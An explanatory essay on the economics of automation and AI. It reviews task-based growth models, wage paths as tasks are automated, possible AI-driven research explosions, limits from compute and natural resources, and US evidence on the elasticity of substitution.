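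Even if capable robots existed in 2030, firms would still have to build them in large numbers. With a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, the AK formula gives growth of 30 percent a year only if each unit of capital produces 1.4 units of output a year. Robots might reach that if they became cheap and could build each other. The date when a robot first matches a person therefore matters less than how quickly its cost falls afterwards, which the post does not estimate.

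### AI research as its own economy

AI research may be more likely to produce an early explosion, because it involves little physical work and AI companies can apply each improvement immediately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster, and this workforce builds still better systems.

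*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies Aghion and colleagues' task model to this loop. In the model, AI companies have a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips for running AI systems. Better AI can do a larger share of research tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, and more work per chip, which he calls efficiency.

As AI becomes capable of more research tasks, the limit that human researchers place on output rises. Greater efficiency provides the machine work needed to approach that limit. In the long run, research output grows only as fast as the slower of these two improvements allows, just as growth in the wider economy depends on both the automation rate and the speed of building machines. If only capability improves, the chips have to cover more and more tasks, and if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still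 need humans limit output.

Tadepalli measures each kind of progress by its return to research. The return for capability is the number of times the human-imposed ceiling doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The return for efficiency is the same measure for the work that the chips can do. If both returns are above one, progress keeps accelerating, even though people always keep some research tasks. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95 percent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he draws the uncertain inputs at random, 49 percent of the draws produce an explosion.

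Human tasks are usually not the main obstacle in these results, since efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of the draws. This is partly because Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61. Lowering only σ to 0.3 would cut the capability estimate from 3.45 to about 1.9, which is still above one. The estimate also depends on his measure of capability, which is the length of software and research tasks that AI completes half the time. That length has doubled every four to seven months, and he assumes that very long tasks become rarer in a regular way. Deciding which research direction to pursue has no obvious length, and people may go on making these judgements for much longer than the trend suggests.

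The model also leaves out the chips that AI companies need for training and experiments. If an AI researcher has a hundred ideas a day but the company can test only five, having more ideas helps little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that a shortage of people, computing power or data could break the self-improvement loop, but that higher output can pay for more computing power and data. Even if AI research alone sped up explosively, bottlenecks in the rest of the economy would still limit output.

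### What can AI companies' own figures show?

AI companies have begun to report that AI speeds up their own research. But Tadepalli notes that each company publishes different statistics, and that it is unclear whether these are the most important ones for predicting an explosion. Some figures that a company could easily collect would be of little use for understanding human bottlenecks.

Imagine a company where people still contribute to 90 percent of code changes. That figure counts any contribution, however brief, so it doesn't measure the human share of the work and is compatible with very different increases in output. If people spend a twentieth of the time they used to spend on each of those changes, and no time on the rest, the same programmers could complete about 22 times as many changes as before. If they spend half the old time, they could complete only 2.2 times as many.

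Programming is only one part of AI research. If it used to take 30 percent of researchers' time, making it instant would speed up research by at most 43 percent. A company could therefore automate most of its programming and see little change in its overall progress, as a model with complementary tasks predicts. But a shortage of chips for experiments would have the same effect, so slow progress alone wouldn't show that people are the bottleneck.

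A clear speed-up wouldn't settle the question either, because people could still be doing much of the research. If researchers can move freely between tasks and machine work is plentiful, automating half of the research tasks doubles research output in the Leontief limit, and automating 29 percent doubles it at σ = 0.5. The required share would be higher if doubling the pace of progress took more than twice as much research.

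A more useful record would show how many hours researchers spend on each kind of task and how that changes as AI improves. If people are the bottleneck, their hours should concentrate on a few tasks that AI can't do, and adding people to those tasks should speed up progress more than adding chips.

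## What happens to wages as the last tasks are automated?

Wages can rise enormously as machines take over tasks, because people become the scarce input in the tasks that remain. But wages can also collapse before the last task is automated. The outcome depends mainly on whether investment in machines keeps pace with automation.

### Two forces on the wage

In a competitive economy, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour. While people do only the human tasks, Korinek and Suh's wage equation rearranges to

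w = A·((Y/A) ÷ (L/h))^(1/σ)

Here Y/A is output divided by general productivity, and L/h is labour per human task. Automation pushes the wage up by raising output, which makes every worker more valuable, and pushes it down by crowding the same workers into fewer tasks, which makes labour in those tasks less scarce. Korinek and Suh call these the productivity effect and the displacement effect.

If machines take over half of the human tasks, labour in each remaining task doubles, so the wage rises only if output more than doubles. In the earlier law office, which has ten times as much capital as labour and σ = 0.5, automating half of the remaining human tasks raises output by a factor of 2.3, from 1.82 to 4.21 deals, and the wage rises from 3.31 to 4.43. Automating half of the rest raises output only to 5.42, and the wage falls to 1.84.

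The exponent 1/σ magnifies both forces, so strong complementarity (low σ) makes wages very high while labour is scarce and makes them fall steeply once it is not. At σ = 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the ratio of output to labour per task lowers the wage by 19 percent. At σ = 0.2, the same fall lowers the wage by 41 percent.

### Two economies with a fixed number of machines

The table gives the wage at different levels of automation in Korinek and Suh's two economies with fixed capital, calculated from their equation with A = 1.

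| Automated share (β) | Wage with K = L, σ = 0.5 | Wage with K = 10L, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 29% | 1.46 | 1.53 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.38 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 4.47 |
| 82% | 1.00 | 6.82 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| 91% (10/11) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first economy, the wage peaks at 29 percent automation and falls back to its starting level at 50 percent. By then output has doubled, and the whole gain has gone to the owners of capital. From that point on, a worker earns the same as a machine.

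In the second economy, workers do very well for much longer. At 82 percent automation, they earn almost seven times their original wage and receive 84 percent of all income. The wage then falls by 85 percent while machines take over the next 9 percent of tasks, even though output rises by about a third. Extrapolating from the first four fifths of automation would have wrongly predicted that wages would keep rising.

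Both collapses end well before full automation, at the point where the economy starts to have too few machines for all the tasks they could do. Past that point, some people do the same tasks as machines, so a worker can't earn more than a machine that does the same job.

### A ceiling that rises until it disappears

With more machines, the peak is higher and comes later. If machines are unlimited, their work costs nothing and all income goes to labour. The wage is then the output ceiling divided by the number of workers:

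A·h^(−1/(1−σ))

This is the highest possible wage for a given human share h. At σ = 0.5, it is 10,000 times A when people do 1 percent of tasks, and it grows without bound as h shrinks toward zero. But when h is exactly zero, no task needs a person, so one worker adds as much as one machine and the wage is A.

For a finite number of machines, the position of the peak has a simple formula at σ = 0.5. If k is the number of machines per worker, the wage is highest when the human share is

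h = 1/√(1 + k)

and it has fallen to A once the human share is 1/(1 + k). With 99 machines per worker, the wage peaks at 90 percent automation, at about 30 times A, and the fall is over at 99 percent. With 9,999 machines per worker, it peaks at 99 percent automation, at about 2,550 times A, and the fall is over at 99.99 percent. The richer the economy is in machines, the closer the peak lies to full automation and the fewer tasks separate the best wages from the worst.

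Korinek and Suh also derive a more realistic upper bound, in which households add machines only while the return compensates them for waiting. With their simulation parameters, the wage at 99 percent automation could reach about 800 times its starting level, if the economy had time to build about 1,900 times as many machines. At 100 percent, the wage is 64 percent below its starting level, however patient the households are.

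The same formula shows how much present-day workers depend on investment. With the capital stock at the start of Korinek and Suh's simulations, the wage peaks when 58 percent of tasks are automated. Machines already do 61 percent, so further automation without new machines would lower wages immediately. With the earlier figures for US business in 2023 (σ = 0.3 and machines doing 81 percent of tasks), automating one more percent of all tasks without new machines would lower the wage by about 6 percent.

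Autor and Kausik (2026) are more optimistic in *Resolving the automation paradox*. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker. While labour's share of income is above that level, automation lowers the share but raises wages, and they conclude that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. In Korinek and Suh's starting economy, the labour share is 66 percent, already below the wage-maximising 71 percent, so more automation would lower wages if capital per worker stayed the same. The gap is small enough that a different estimate of σ or of the capital stock could reverse this result.

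### The race between automation and investment

With A and L constant, the wage equation also gives the growth rate of wages:

wage growth = (output growth − x)/σ

where x is the automation rate. The table applies this to the earlier saving example, in which σ is 0.5 and capital can grow by at most 20 percent a year in the long run. Machines never quite finish taking over the tasks in any row.

| Automation rate (x) | Long-run output growth | Long-run wage growth | Labour's share of income |
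|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 72% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | Falls to zero |
| 15% | 20% | 10% | Falls to zero |
| 25% | 20% | None; wages fall to A | Falls to zero |

Up to an automation rate of 10 percent, faster automation means faster wage growth. Above 10 percent, the economy can't build machines any faster, so extra automation only crowds workers together. Above 20 percent, automation outruns investment altogether and wages collapse, although people always keep some tasks. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the two turning points are 9 and 18 percent. (For automation rates between the two, their printed result has labour's share going to one, but their own proof gives zero.)

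Wages grow fastest at an automation rate of 10 percent, which is also the rate at which labour's share of income starts to vanish. A shrinking labour share is therefore a poor guide to how workers are doing. At a rate of 15 percent, workers receive a negligible share of income in the long run, but their wages still double about every seven years.

### How labour can keep two thirds of income

The economy Aghion and colleagues describe, with a constant automation rate, stays in the upper part of this table. Capital's share of income rises from zero and levels off at around one third, so labour keeps about two thirds even though people end up doing almost none of the tasks.

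The ratio of capital's share to labour's share shows how this is possible:

capital's share ÷ labour's share = (β/h)^(1/σ)·(K/L)^ρ

Automation raises the first factor, and investment lowers the second, because ρ is negative when σ is below one.

At σ = 0.5, once automation is nearly complete, each halving of the human share multiplies the first factor by four. If machines per worker also quadruple with each halving, labour keeps its share of income. If they more than double but don't quadruple, labour's share shrinks while wages keep rising. If they grow by less than a factor of two, wages eventually fall to A.

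The steady labour share and the collapse therefore come from the same formula with σ below one. Aghion and colleagues choose a rate of automation slow enough for investment to keep up, while Korinek and Suh also consider faster rates. In a footnote crediting Pascual Restrepo, Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that capital's share can go to one if automation is too fast relative to investment. If σ were one, capital's share would equal β, and labour's share would vanish at any speed of automation.

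Labour's two-thirds share also depends on how much people save. In the long run, capital's share in the simulation is (s/(g + δ))^ρ, where g is now the growth rate of output. At σ = 0.5, with growth of 2 percent and δ at 5 percent, labour gets about two thirds if people save 21 percent of output, but only 53 percent if they save 15 percent. More saving raises labour's share because it makes machines cheaper.

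### Wages in the four scenarios

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the wage starts at about 1.4 and A is 0.5, so a wage that collapses to A loses nearly two thirds of its starting value.

| Scenario | Path of wages |
|---|---|
| Business as usual | Rise indefinitely, roughly in step with output |
| Baseline AGI (20 years) | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI (5 years) | Collapse after about three years |
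| Burst of automation | Collapse early, start to recover around year nine, then keep growing |

In the two AGI scenarios, the wage stays at 0.5 forever while output grows by 18 percent a year. The burst scenario looks much the same at first, but wages rise above A once investment catches up and the remaining human tasks limit output again. A worker in year five would see the same low wage in either case, and only the difficulty of the remaining tasks would determine whether it was temporary.

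Investment can also lower wages before it raises them. Korinek and Suh extend their model so that newly automated tasks need their own hardware. At first, each new machine pushes some workers into the remaining human tasks, which lowers the wage. Once machines have replaced everyone on the newly automated tasks, additional machines raise output without displacing anyone, and wages rise. Wages could therefore fall years after AI first becomes able to do the work.

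### How much depends on capital by 2030

In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for the US economy, wages depend strongly on the supply of capital even in the near future. In the extreme scenario, if the capital stock grows by 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital, the average wage in 2030 is 9.2 percent lower than it would be without AI. If the capital stock grows by 3 percent, their preferred value, the wage is 9.7 percent higher. If investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged price, the wage is 30.1 percent higher.

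Output is well above its path without AI in all three cases, and labour's share of income falls from 60 percent to between 41 and 49 percent. The wage can fall when AI takes over many tasks but saves little on each. The income from those tasks then goes to owners of capital, and the productivity gain is too small to offset workers' loss.

The average also combines very different effects on workers' wages, because people can't move instantly to the tasks that still require human labor. At the preferred value, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and wages in all other occupations are 33.6 percent higher.

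In another extension of Korinek and Suh's model, each worker can do tasks only up to a fixed level of difficulty. Workers whose abilities machines have matched earn A, while a shrinking group at the top earns more and more. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, find a similar pattern in a model that treats human and artificial labour as substitutes. Near full automation, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs are left, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. High pay for the last human jobs therefore doesn't depend on σ being below one, and it is a poor guide to how workers as a whole are faring.

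### Wages after the last task

In the task model, a worker can always find something useful to do after full automation, but earns only what it would cost to have a machine do it. Restrepo (2025) likewise finds that wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replace human work. Some economists argue that comparative advantage will protect workers, since people and machines will always gain from trade. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) responds that comparative advantage does not guarantee the size of those gains. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines at some tasks, yet the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

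The wage after full automation is therefore low only if general productivity, A, is low. If A keeps growing, wages grow with it, and Korinek and Suh show that automating research could restart wage growth after a collapse. In their simulation, workers would earn as much as at the start once A had risen from 0.5 to 1.4, though their wages would be a tiny share of a far larger output.

Scarce natural resources, by contrast, can lower wages. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor that receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine. Households add machines until the return on capital falls to 14 percent, and because wages equal that return, they end up at 0.14 instead of 0.5. Wages fall even though some tasks are never automated, because scarce resources stop investment from keeping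 up with automation. Trammell and Korinek conclude that whether wages would rise or fall under full automation depends on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources, and which inputs new technology makes more productive.

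## Does every task have to be automated?

Some tasks could stay with people forever without limiting output. The models so far exclude this because they apply a single σ below one to every task, so a fixed supply of haircuts would eventually limit output just as a fixed supply of electricity would. If people don't need an ever-growing number of haircuts, machines need to take over only the tasks that growth depends on.

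### Bottleneck and supplementary work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if total output can't grow without limit unless the quantity of that work, or the extra output from one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if total output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. His examples of bottlenecks include food, shelter, energy, logistics and science. Arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and judicial work may be supplementary, since people value them but wouldn't treat a smaller supply as a crisis.

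Restrepo offers these lists only as illustrations, and some entries are doubtful. His production function covers how much people value goods as well as how tasks produce them. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a reply to his chapter, that people shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. Hospitality and live music could therefore matter more in a very rich economy than they do today.

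In a CES economy, no task is supplementary. With A = 1, the price of a task is

(Y/X)^(1/σ)

where X is the amount of that task. If X stays fixed while Y grows without limit, the price does too, at any finite σ. The table shows what happens when the supply of some tasks stays fixed and all others become unlimited.

| Production function | Total output | Price of the scarce tasks | Their share of spending |
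|---|---|---|---|
| CES, σ below one | Approaches a ceiling | Levels off | Rises to 100% |
| CES, σ = 1 | No limit | No limit | Constant |
| CES, σ above one | No limit | No limit | Falls to zero |
| Scarce tasks are supplementary | No limit | Levels off | Falls to zero |

Whether σ is above or below one therefore doesn't determine whether people keep any tasks. If machines can do a task at some finite cost, people can keep it permanently only if the task's price stops rising before it reaches that cost.

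Thompson and colleagues describe a family of production functions in which every task is supplementary. For two tasks, a simple member of this family is

Y = ½·(X₁ + X₂ + √((X₁ + X₂)² + 4·X₁·X₂))

With one unit of the second task, output is 11.8 when there are 10 units of the first and about 1,002 when there are 1,000. As the first task becomes plentiful, output approaches X₁ + 2·X₂, so a unit of the second task is never worth more than two units of output. If a machine needed compute (computing power) worth three units of output to do one unit of the second task, people would keep doing that task forever, and output would still grow without limit.

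These two tasks are substitutes, but an economy can include both substitutes and complements. Energy, food and transport might be complements, while handmade pottery adds a modest amount of value on top. A CES function with one σ can't represent such an economy, so the disagreement is partly about the production function.

### Why output becomes proportional to compute

Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute per unit, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. For physical work, he treats compute as a bundle of computing power and energy, with computers controlling the necessary machines.

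Under these assumptions, output grows without limit, because spreading compute evenly over all tasks would raise output in proportion to compute. Suppose only people did some bottleneck task. The number of people is limited, so the quantity of the task stays bounded and its price has to rise without limit. Eventually the price exceeds the cost of the compute needed to do the task, and firms start using computers for it. Firms may never automate supplementary work, however.

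A law office can serve as a small model of the economy. Each deal takes one draft and one negotiation, and each of the office's ten lawyers can do one of either a day. Without computers, they close five deals a day. Once computers can do both tasks, a draft takes one unit of compute and a negotiation takes four. The lawyers save the most compute by negotiating, and their ten negotiations a day save 40 units. With 960 units of compute a day, the office has the equivalent of 1,000. Each deal takes five units, so the office closes 200 deals a day.

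If all work is a bottleneck, the general formula is

Y = A·(Q + H)

where Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute needed to replace all the workers in their most valuable use, and A is output per unit of compute. In the law office, A is one fifth. The formula is linear because the production function has constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as much of every task gives twice as much output. The elasticity between tasks affects A but not the shape of the formula.

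Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), which is 4 percent in the law office. With ten times as much compute, this share falls to about 0.4 percent, although the lawyers' contribution is still worth eight deals a day. Supplementary work doesn't prevent this decline, because firms would automate it if its wage rose above the cost of the compute needed to replace it. Total labour income therefore stays bounded while output keeps growing.

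The decline could still take a while. Restrepo uses 2023 data to put the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, and puts a human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have 8,000 to 8 million times the capacity of the world's computers. If compute doubled every ten months, as the total compute of Nvidia's chips has recently, it would match all human brains after 11 to 19 years. Labour's share could be as high as one half at that point if software used compute about as efficiently as the brain does.

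In this model, full automation can raise or lower wages, depending on the starting point. Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they would in an economy without automation, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce as before. In the law office, going from no automation to full automation raises each lawyer's pay from 0.5 to 0.8 deals a day. Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated. If computers could draft but not negotiate, and there were compute to spare, all ten lawyers would negotiate and each would earn one deal a day. Automating negotiation would then cut their pay to 0.8. Restrepo's guarantee fails if workers need land or other scarce inputs, since workers in the zone without AI would have to compete for them with the rest of the economy.

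### Automated science without an explosion

In an extension of the model, compute also does research. If compute grows at rate g, and φ again describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones, output grows in the long run at the rate

g·(1 + 1/(1−φ))

The first term comes from extra compute in production, and the second from new ideas found using that compute. With φ at −2 and compute growing by 30 percent a year, output grows by 40 percent a year. This growth requires no population growth and no human researchers.

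In Restrepo's model, growth doesn't explode because he takes g, the growth rate of compute, as given. Better ideas make each unit of compute more productive, but they don't make compute grow faster. If firms instead bought compute with a fixed share of output, growth would keep accelerating, as it does in Aghion and colleagues' model once machines make both goods and ideas. Restrepo acknowledges that an explosion would require an exploding supply of compute, so his result follows from not modeling how people produce compute.

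Thompson and colleagues also criticise this omission, but they worry that compute will grow too slowly. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, although graphics chips kept improving for longer. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, but they eventually reach theoretical limits too. Without further progress in either, doubling compute would double its cost.

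Such constant costs wouldn't necessarily stop growth, because AK growth requires only enough saving to more than replace worn-out machines. Thompson and colleagues think the supply of compute could stay bounded, because in 2025 many tasks still cost far more to do with AI than with people. If costs fall slowly, firms may have little reason to invest in the compute that full automation would require.

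### Does the last task ever go?

Restrepo assumes that computers become able to do every task. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model how computers might gain that ability. Whenever people or machines perform a task, they generate data that make machines better at it. Machine productivity is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power η (eta), which lies between zero and one. At η = 0.2, ten times as much data makes machines about 1.6 times as productive.

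In the basic version, the amount of capital is fixed and data help only with the task that generated them. Machines then take over every task in the limit if

σ ≤ 1/η

At η = 0.2, the threshold is a σ of 5. The threshold is above one for every permitted η, and complementary tasks have a σ below one, so they always end up automated. This happens because an economy with complementary tasks can't neglect any of them. It keeps producing even the tasks that machines do worst, and this work generates the data that machines need to improve.

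If σ is above the threshold and tasks differ enough in how useful their data are, automation stays incomplete. Capital concentrates on the tasks machines already do well, which then generate more data, while people keep doing the rest. But if data from each task help with every other task, directly or through a chain of related tasks, machines take over all tasks in the limit at any σ.

The human share can nevertheless shrink extremely slowly. With capital fixed, it eventually falls in proportion to

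t^(−η/(1−η))

where t is time. At η = 0.2, halving the human share takes 16 times as long as the process has taken so far. If people still did 10 percent of tasks after 20 years on this path, they would do 5 percent after 320 years and 1 percent after 200,000. At η = 0.5, these dates would be year 40 and year 200. People keep the remaining tasks because they do them more cheaply, even though machines could do them too.

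Farboodi and colleagues find that if capital also accumulates, output becomes infinite at a finite date while wages stagnate. In the basic version of their model, wages grow without limit only if automation stays incomplete, which requires tasks to be close substitutes. Complementarity raises wages for any given level of machine productivity, but it harms workers in the long run because it keeps them working on the tasks that machines can't yet do well, and their work supplies the data that trains the machines.

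Neither model can establish that the last task will be automated, because both assume that machines can do every task at some finite cost. People would still have to do any task that machines could never do, however much compute or data they had. Jones and Tonetti simulate outcomes both with and without such tasks, and leave the question open.

### Jobs reserved for people

A society might reserve some tasks for people even if machines could do them cheaply. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They doubt that all such jobs would last. If AI judges proved clearly fairer than human judges, leaving cases to people could become hard to defend. If robots became good enough, a congregation might not be able to tell whether its priest was human.

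The demand for human athletes may last longer. Thompson and colleagues argue that computers can't replace them because human struggle and achievement give sport its value. Restrepo responds to the general objection that some work needs a human touch by arguing that enough compute can make up for its absence. He imagines a tireless AI therapist who knows the patient perfectly. His argument is plausible when people mainly want a result, such as recovery from an illness. It is less plausible when they pay to see a person make the effort, as at the Olympics, where a motorcycle can't replace a sprinter even though it is faster.

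How much output is lost by reserving a job for people depends on whether the work is a bottleneck. When tasks are complementary, the loss eventually reaches almost all potential output, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation of slowed automation. In the earlier two-task example with supplementary work, a ban on automating the second task doesn't reduce output if machines would be too expensive to use for it anyway. If machines needed the same compute for both tasks, the ban would lower output by about 17 percent in the long run, but growth would continue at the same rate.

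A ban also removes Restrepo's limit on wages, because firms can no longer replace expensive workers with compute. In a CES economy with σ at or above one, pay in reserved jobs could then rise without limit. If the work is supplementary, pay still levels off because the value of the work levels off. Legal protection could therefore preserve the jobs of judges or priests without giving them a steady share of economic growth.

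### When one overseer remains

Growiec compares Kodak and Instagram to illustrate the difference between partly and fully automating a service. Kodak automated parts of its business for decades and employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak. Instagram started in 2010 with a team of fifteen and sold for over a billion dollars two years later. In Growiec's interpretation, Kodak still needed people to provide its service, while Instagram let users share pictures without any human work on the company's side.

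Instagram still needed programmers, however, so it wasn't literally fully automated, but an extra photo required no extra work from them. Growiec's other example, Amazon's replacement of bookshops, fits less well. Amazon removed the shop assistant from the sale, but people still had to pack and deliver each additional order.

For the purpose of the output ceiling, a process is fully automated when producing more requires no more human time. Counting the people who remain can't establish this. Imagine a fleet of self-driving cars whose remote overseers step in when a car gets stuck:

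- If each car needs one minute of help for every ten hours of driving, one overseer can look after at most 600 cars. The human share is tiny, but the number of overseers still limits the size of the fleet.
- If one person sets the rules for the whole fleet, whatever its size, the fleet can grow without more human work. It is fully automated in the relevant sense even though someone still works there.
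- If the law requires a human director who has nothing to do, the job may last indefinitely without affecting output at all.

In the first case, the limit might be too high to matter, since a million overseers could support 600 million cars. Better software could raise it further by reducing how often cars need help. Growiec similarly notes that firms can split the remaining human step into smaller steps and automate some of those. The human share then keeps shrinking but may never reach zero, as it does under a constant automation rate.

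Whether output is bounded also depends on how the automated steps are spread across services. Suppose an economy has 100 services of 20 steps each, and machines do 95 percent of all steps. They might do every step in 95 of the services, or all but one step in every service. If the steps within a service are complements but the services can replace one another, output has no ceiling in the first case but has one in the second, even though the automated share is the same.

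Thompson and colleagues propose a definition of AGI that fits the first case. Under their definition, AI needs to be able to do only enough tasks for output to grow without limit, even if it can't do the rest. If the services were complements instead, the five that machines couldn't provide would still limit output.

### What limits output next?

The ceiling formula applies to any input whose supply stays fixed while everything else becomes unlimited, so removing the human limit may only expose another one. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that physical production will be the limit. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual work. They treat the sectors as complements, with an elasticity of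 substitution of 0.6 borrowed from estimates for capital and labour in US manufacturing.

If physical output stays fixed, unlimited intelligence raises total output by a finite factor. The earlier cost-share formula gives a factor of 2.8 if half of all spending goes to the intelligence sector, and 5.2 if two thirds does. The gain is larger if displaced office workers move into physical work. But even if AI capital doubles every six months and does every intelligence task, output eventually stops rising.

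However, human work still sets the ultimate limit in this model. Kording and Marinescu treat physical capital and labour as complements too, so an economy that kept adding trucks and hospital buildings would eventually run short of people to work with them. Robots that could replace those people would remove the limit. Kording and Marinescu expect this to take much longer than automating office work, because robot prices have fallen more slowly than AI prices. An industrial robot cost over $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, while the price of a given AI task has recently halved about every six months. Robot prices could fall faster once robots build other robots, but the model doesn't include this possibility.

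Natural resources would remain scarce even with such robots. Korinek and Suh distinguish inputs that people can produce, such as chips and chip factories, from those in fixed supply, such as land, minerals and sunlight. A shortage of chip factories could hold back output for years, but investment can end it, whereas no investment can create more rare earth minerals. In the very long run, matter or energy may limit output.

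How much a resource limit restricts output again depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between the resource and other inputs. Korinek and Suh's model with minerals sets σ at one, so unlimited machines would still bring unlimited output. If minerals were complements to other inputs and received 10 percent of spending, unlimited amounts of everything else would raise output only tenfold at σ = 0.5 and 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3. These figures overstate the restriction if recycling, new materials or new sources can increase the effective supply of minerals. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

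He also cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, about 10³³ times the 2023 level. Growth of 2 percent a year would take about 3,800 years to reach that limit. If compute kept doubling every ten months, it would get there in about 90 years.

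## What do the data say about limits set by human tasks?

US data are consistent with human tasks holding back output, but the strength of this effect could lie anywhere in a wide range. Economists can't observe the elasticity of substitution between tasks directly, so they infer it, mainly from past growth and how firms respond to prices and wages.

### A smaller share of income for computers

Computing power comes closer than any other input to having become unlimited. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the number of transistors per chip has risen about 50 million-fold since the 1970s. Yet the share of US private business income going to information technology rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

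A σ below one predicts such a fall in computers' share of income, because the price of computing then drops faster than its quantity rises. Jones also notes, in a passage Conversable Economist quotes, that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive. This is weaker evidence than the falling share, because it would also be true at σ = 1, where output has no ceiling. If computers' share stayed at 3.5 percent, 50 million times as much computing would raise output by only 86 percent.

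The size of the fall is harder to interpret than its direction. Even a tenfold rise in computing power relative to all other inputs since 2000 would have cut computers' share from 4.3 percent to about 0.4 percent at σ = 0.5, and to 0.02 percent at σ = 0.3, if computers still did the same tasks. Under the same assumptions, a drop to 3.0 percent would imply a σ of about 0.86. But computers have also taken over new tasks, which raises their share. With σ at 0.3, they would need to do about 4.5 times as many tasks as in 2000 for their share to be 3.0 percent. The chart is consistent with either a higher σ or a lower σ with many new tasks, and these imply very different ceilings on output.

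Other causes could have lowered the share. The yearly cost of using a computer includes interest and the value it loses as better models appear, so lower interest rates or slower price declines would reduce that cost. The figures cover information processing equipment, so they might not include spending that shifted from equipment to software.

The data also end before most of the AI boom. According to the Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), US business investment in computers and related equipment rose from an annual rate of $146 billion in the third quarter of 2023 to $384 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Even if this investment raises computers' share of income, σ could still be below one, because AI gives computers new tasks. Shortages could also raise the share, because when σ is below one, buyers spend more on an input that becomes more expensive. Korean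 export prices for memory chips rose 28 percent between March 2025 and May 2026.

### Separating better machines from better workers

Jones and Tonetti use growth accounting to look for the same limits in the whole economy. Their main data cover US private business from 1950 to 2023. They also study agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and the computer, motor vehicle, retail and software industries from 1987 to 2017. They try to explain total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra capital and labour don't account for. In private business it was 1.2 percent a year.

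Assuming competitive markets, they calculate from the income shares of capital and labour that each worker's effective contribution grew by 2.3 percent a year, while that of each unit of capital shrank by 1.0 percent a year. The economist Alwyn Young had already found this pattern in other US data. Automation can explain why the effective contribution of each unit of capital shrank even though machines improved so much. Capital had to cover more and more tasks, while workers concentrated on fewer.

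The next step is to remove the effect of this concentration. With an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year and σ at 0.3, it adds 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percent a year, to each worker's contribution. Subtracting that from 2.3 percent leaves −0.1 percent for people getting better at their tasks and for general productivity combined. Machines' lead over people, meaning how much faster they improve, then follows from

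productivity growth = improvement in people and general productivity + capital's share × machines' lead

Capital's share averaged 35 percent, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

Both numbers depend on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour, on average, as the other tasks people still do. If they are right, people and general productivity contributed at most −0.1 percent, and machines' lead is at least 3.6 points. They justify the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as complex calculation, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks that are easy for people, such as walking, tend to be hard for machines. People do hard tasks slowly, so those tasks take up a lot of labour and should be automated first.

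The paradox has exceptions, such as operating a lift, which was easy for people but was automated long ago. If newly automated tasks used only half as much labour as the average human task, the concentration effect would be half as large, and machines' lead in private business would almost vanish. Jones and Tonetti say future work could test the assumption, but they have not yet tested it.

### A language model as historian

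The automation rate of 1.7 percent comes from estimates by ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti chose over hiring research assistants to read through the history of each industry. They asked it to list about 150 tasks that are essential in each sector, that people could do in principle, and that already existed in 1950. Then they asked it how far machines had taken over each task, decade by decade, with percentages for partly automated ones. The automated share β is the plain average over all the tasks.

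| Year | Automated share of tasks (β) | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 42% |

The plain average gives replacing a telephone switchboard the same weight as replacing a payroll clerk. Jones and Tonetti argue that this is correct in their model, because the productivity figures already reflect each task's importance. But the average still depends on how finely the list divides the work. Twenty assembly-line steps listed separately count twenty times as much as a single entry for "management".

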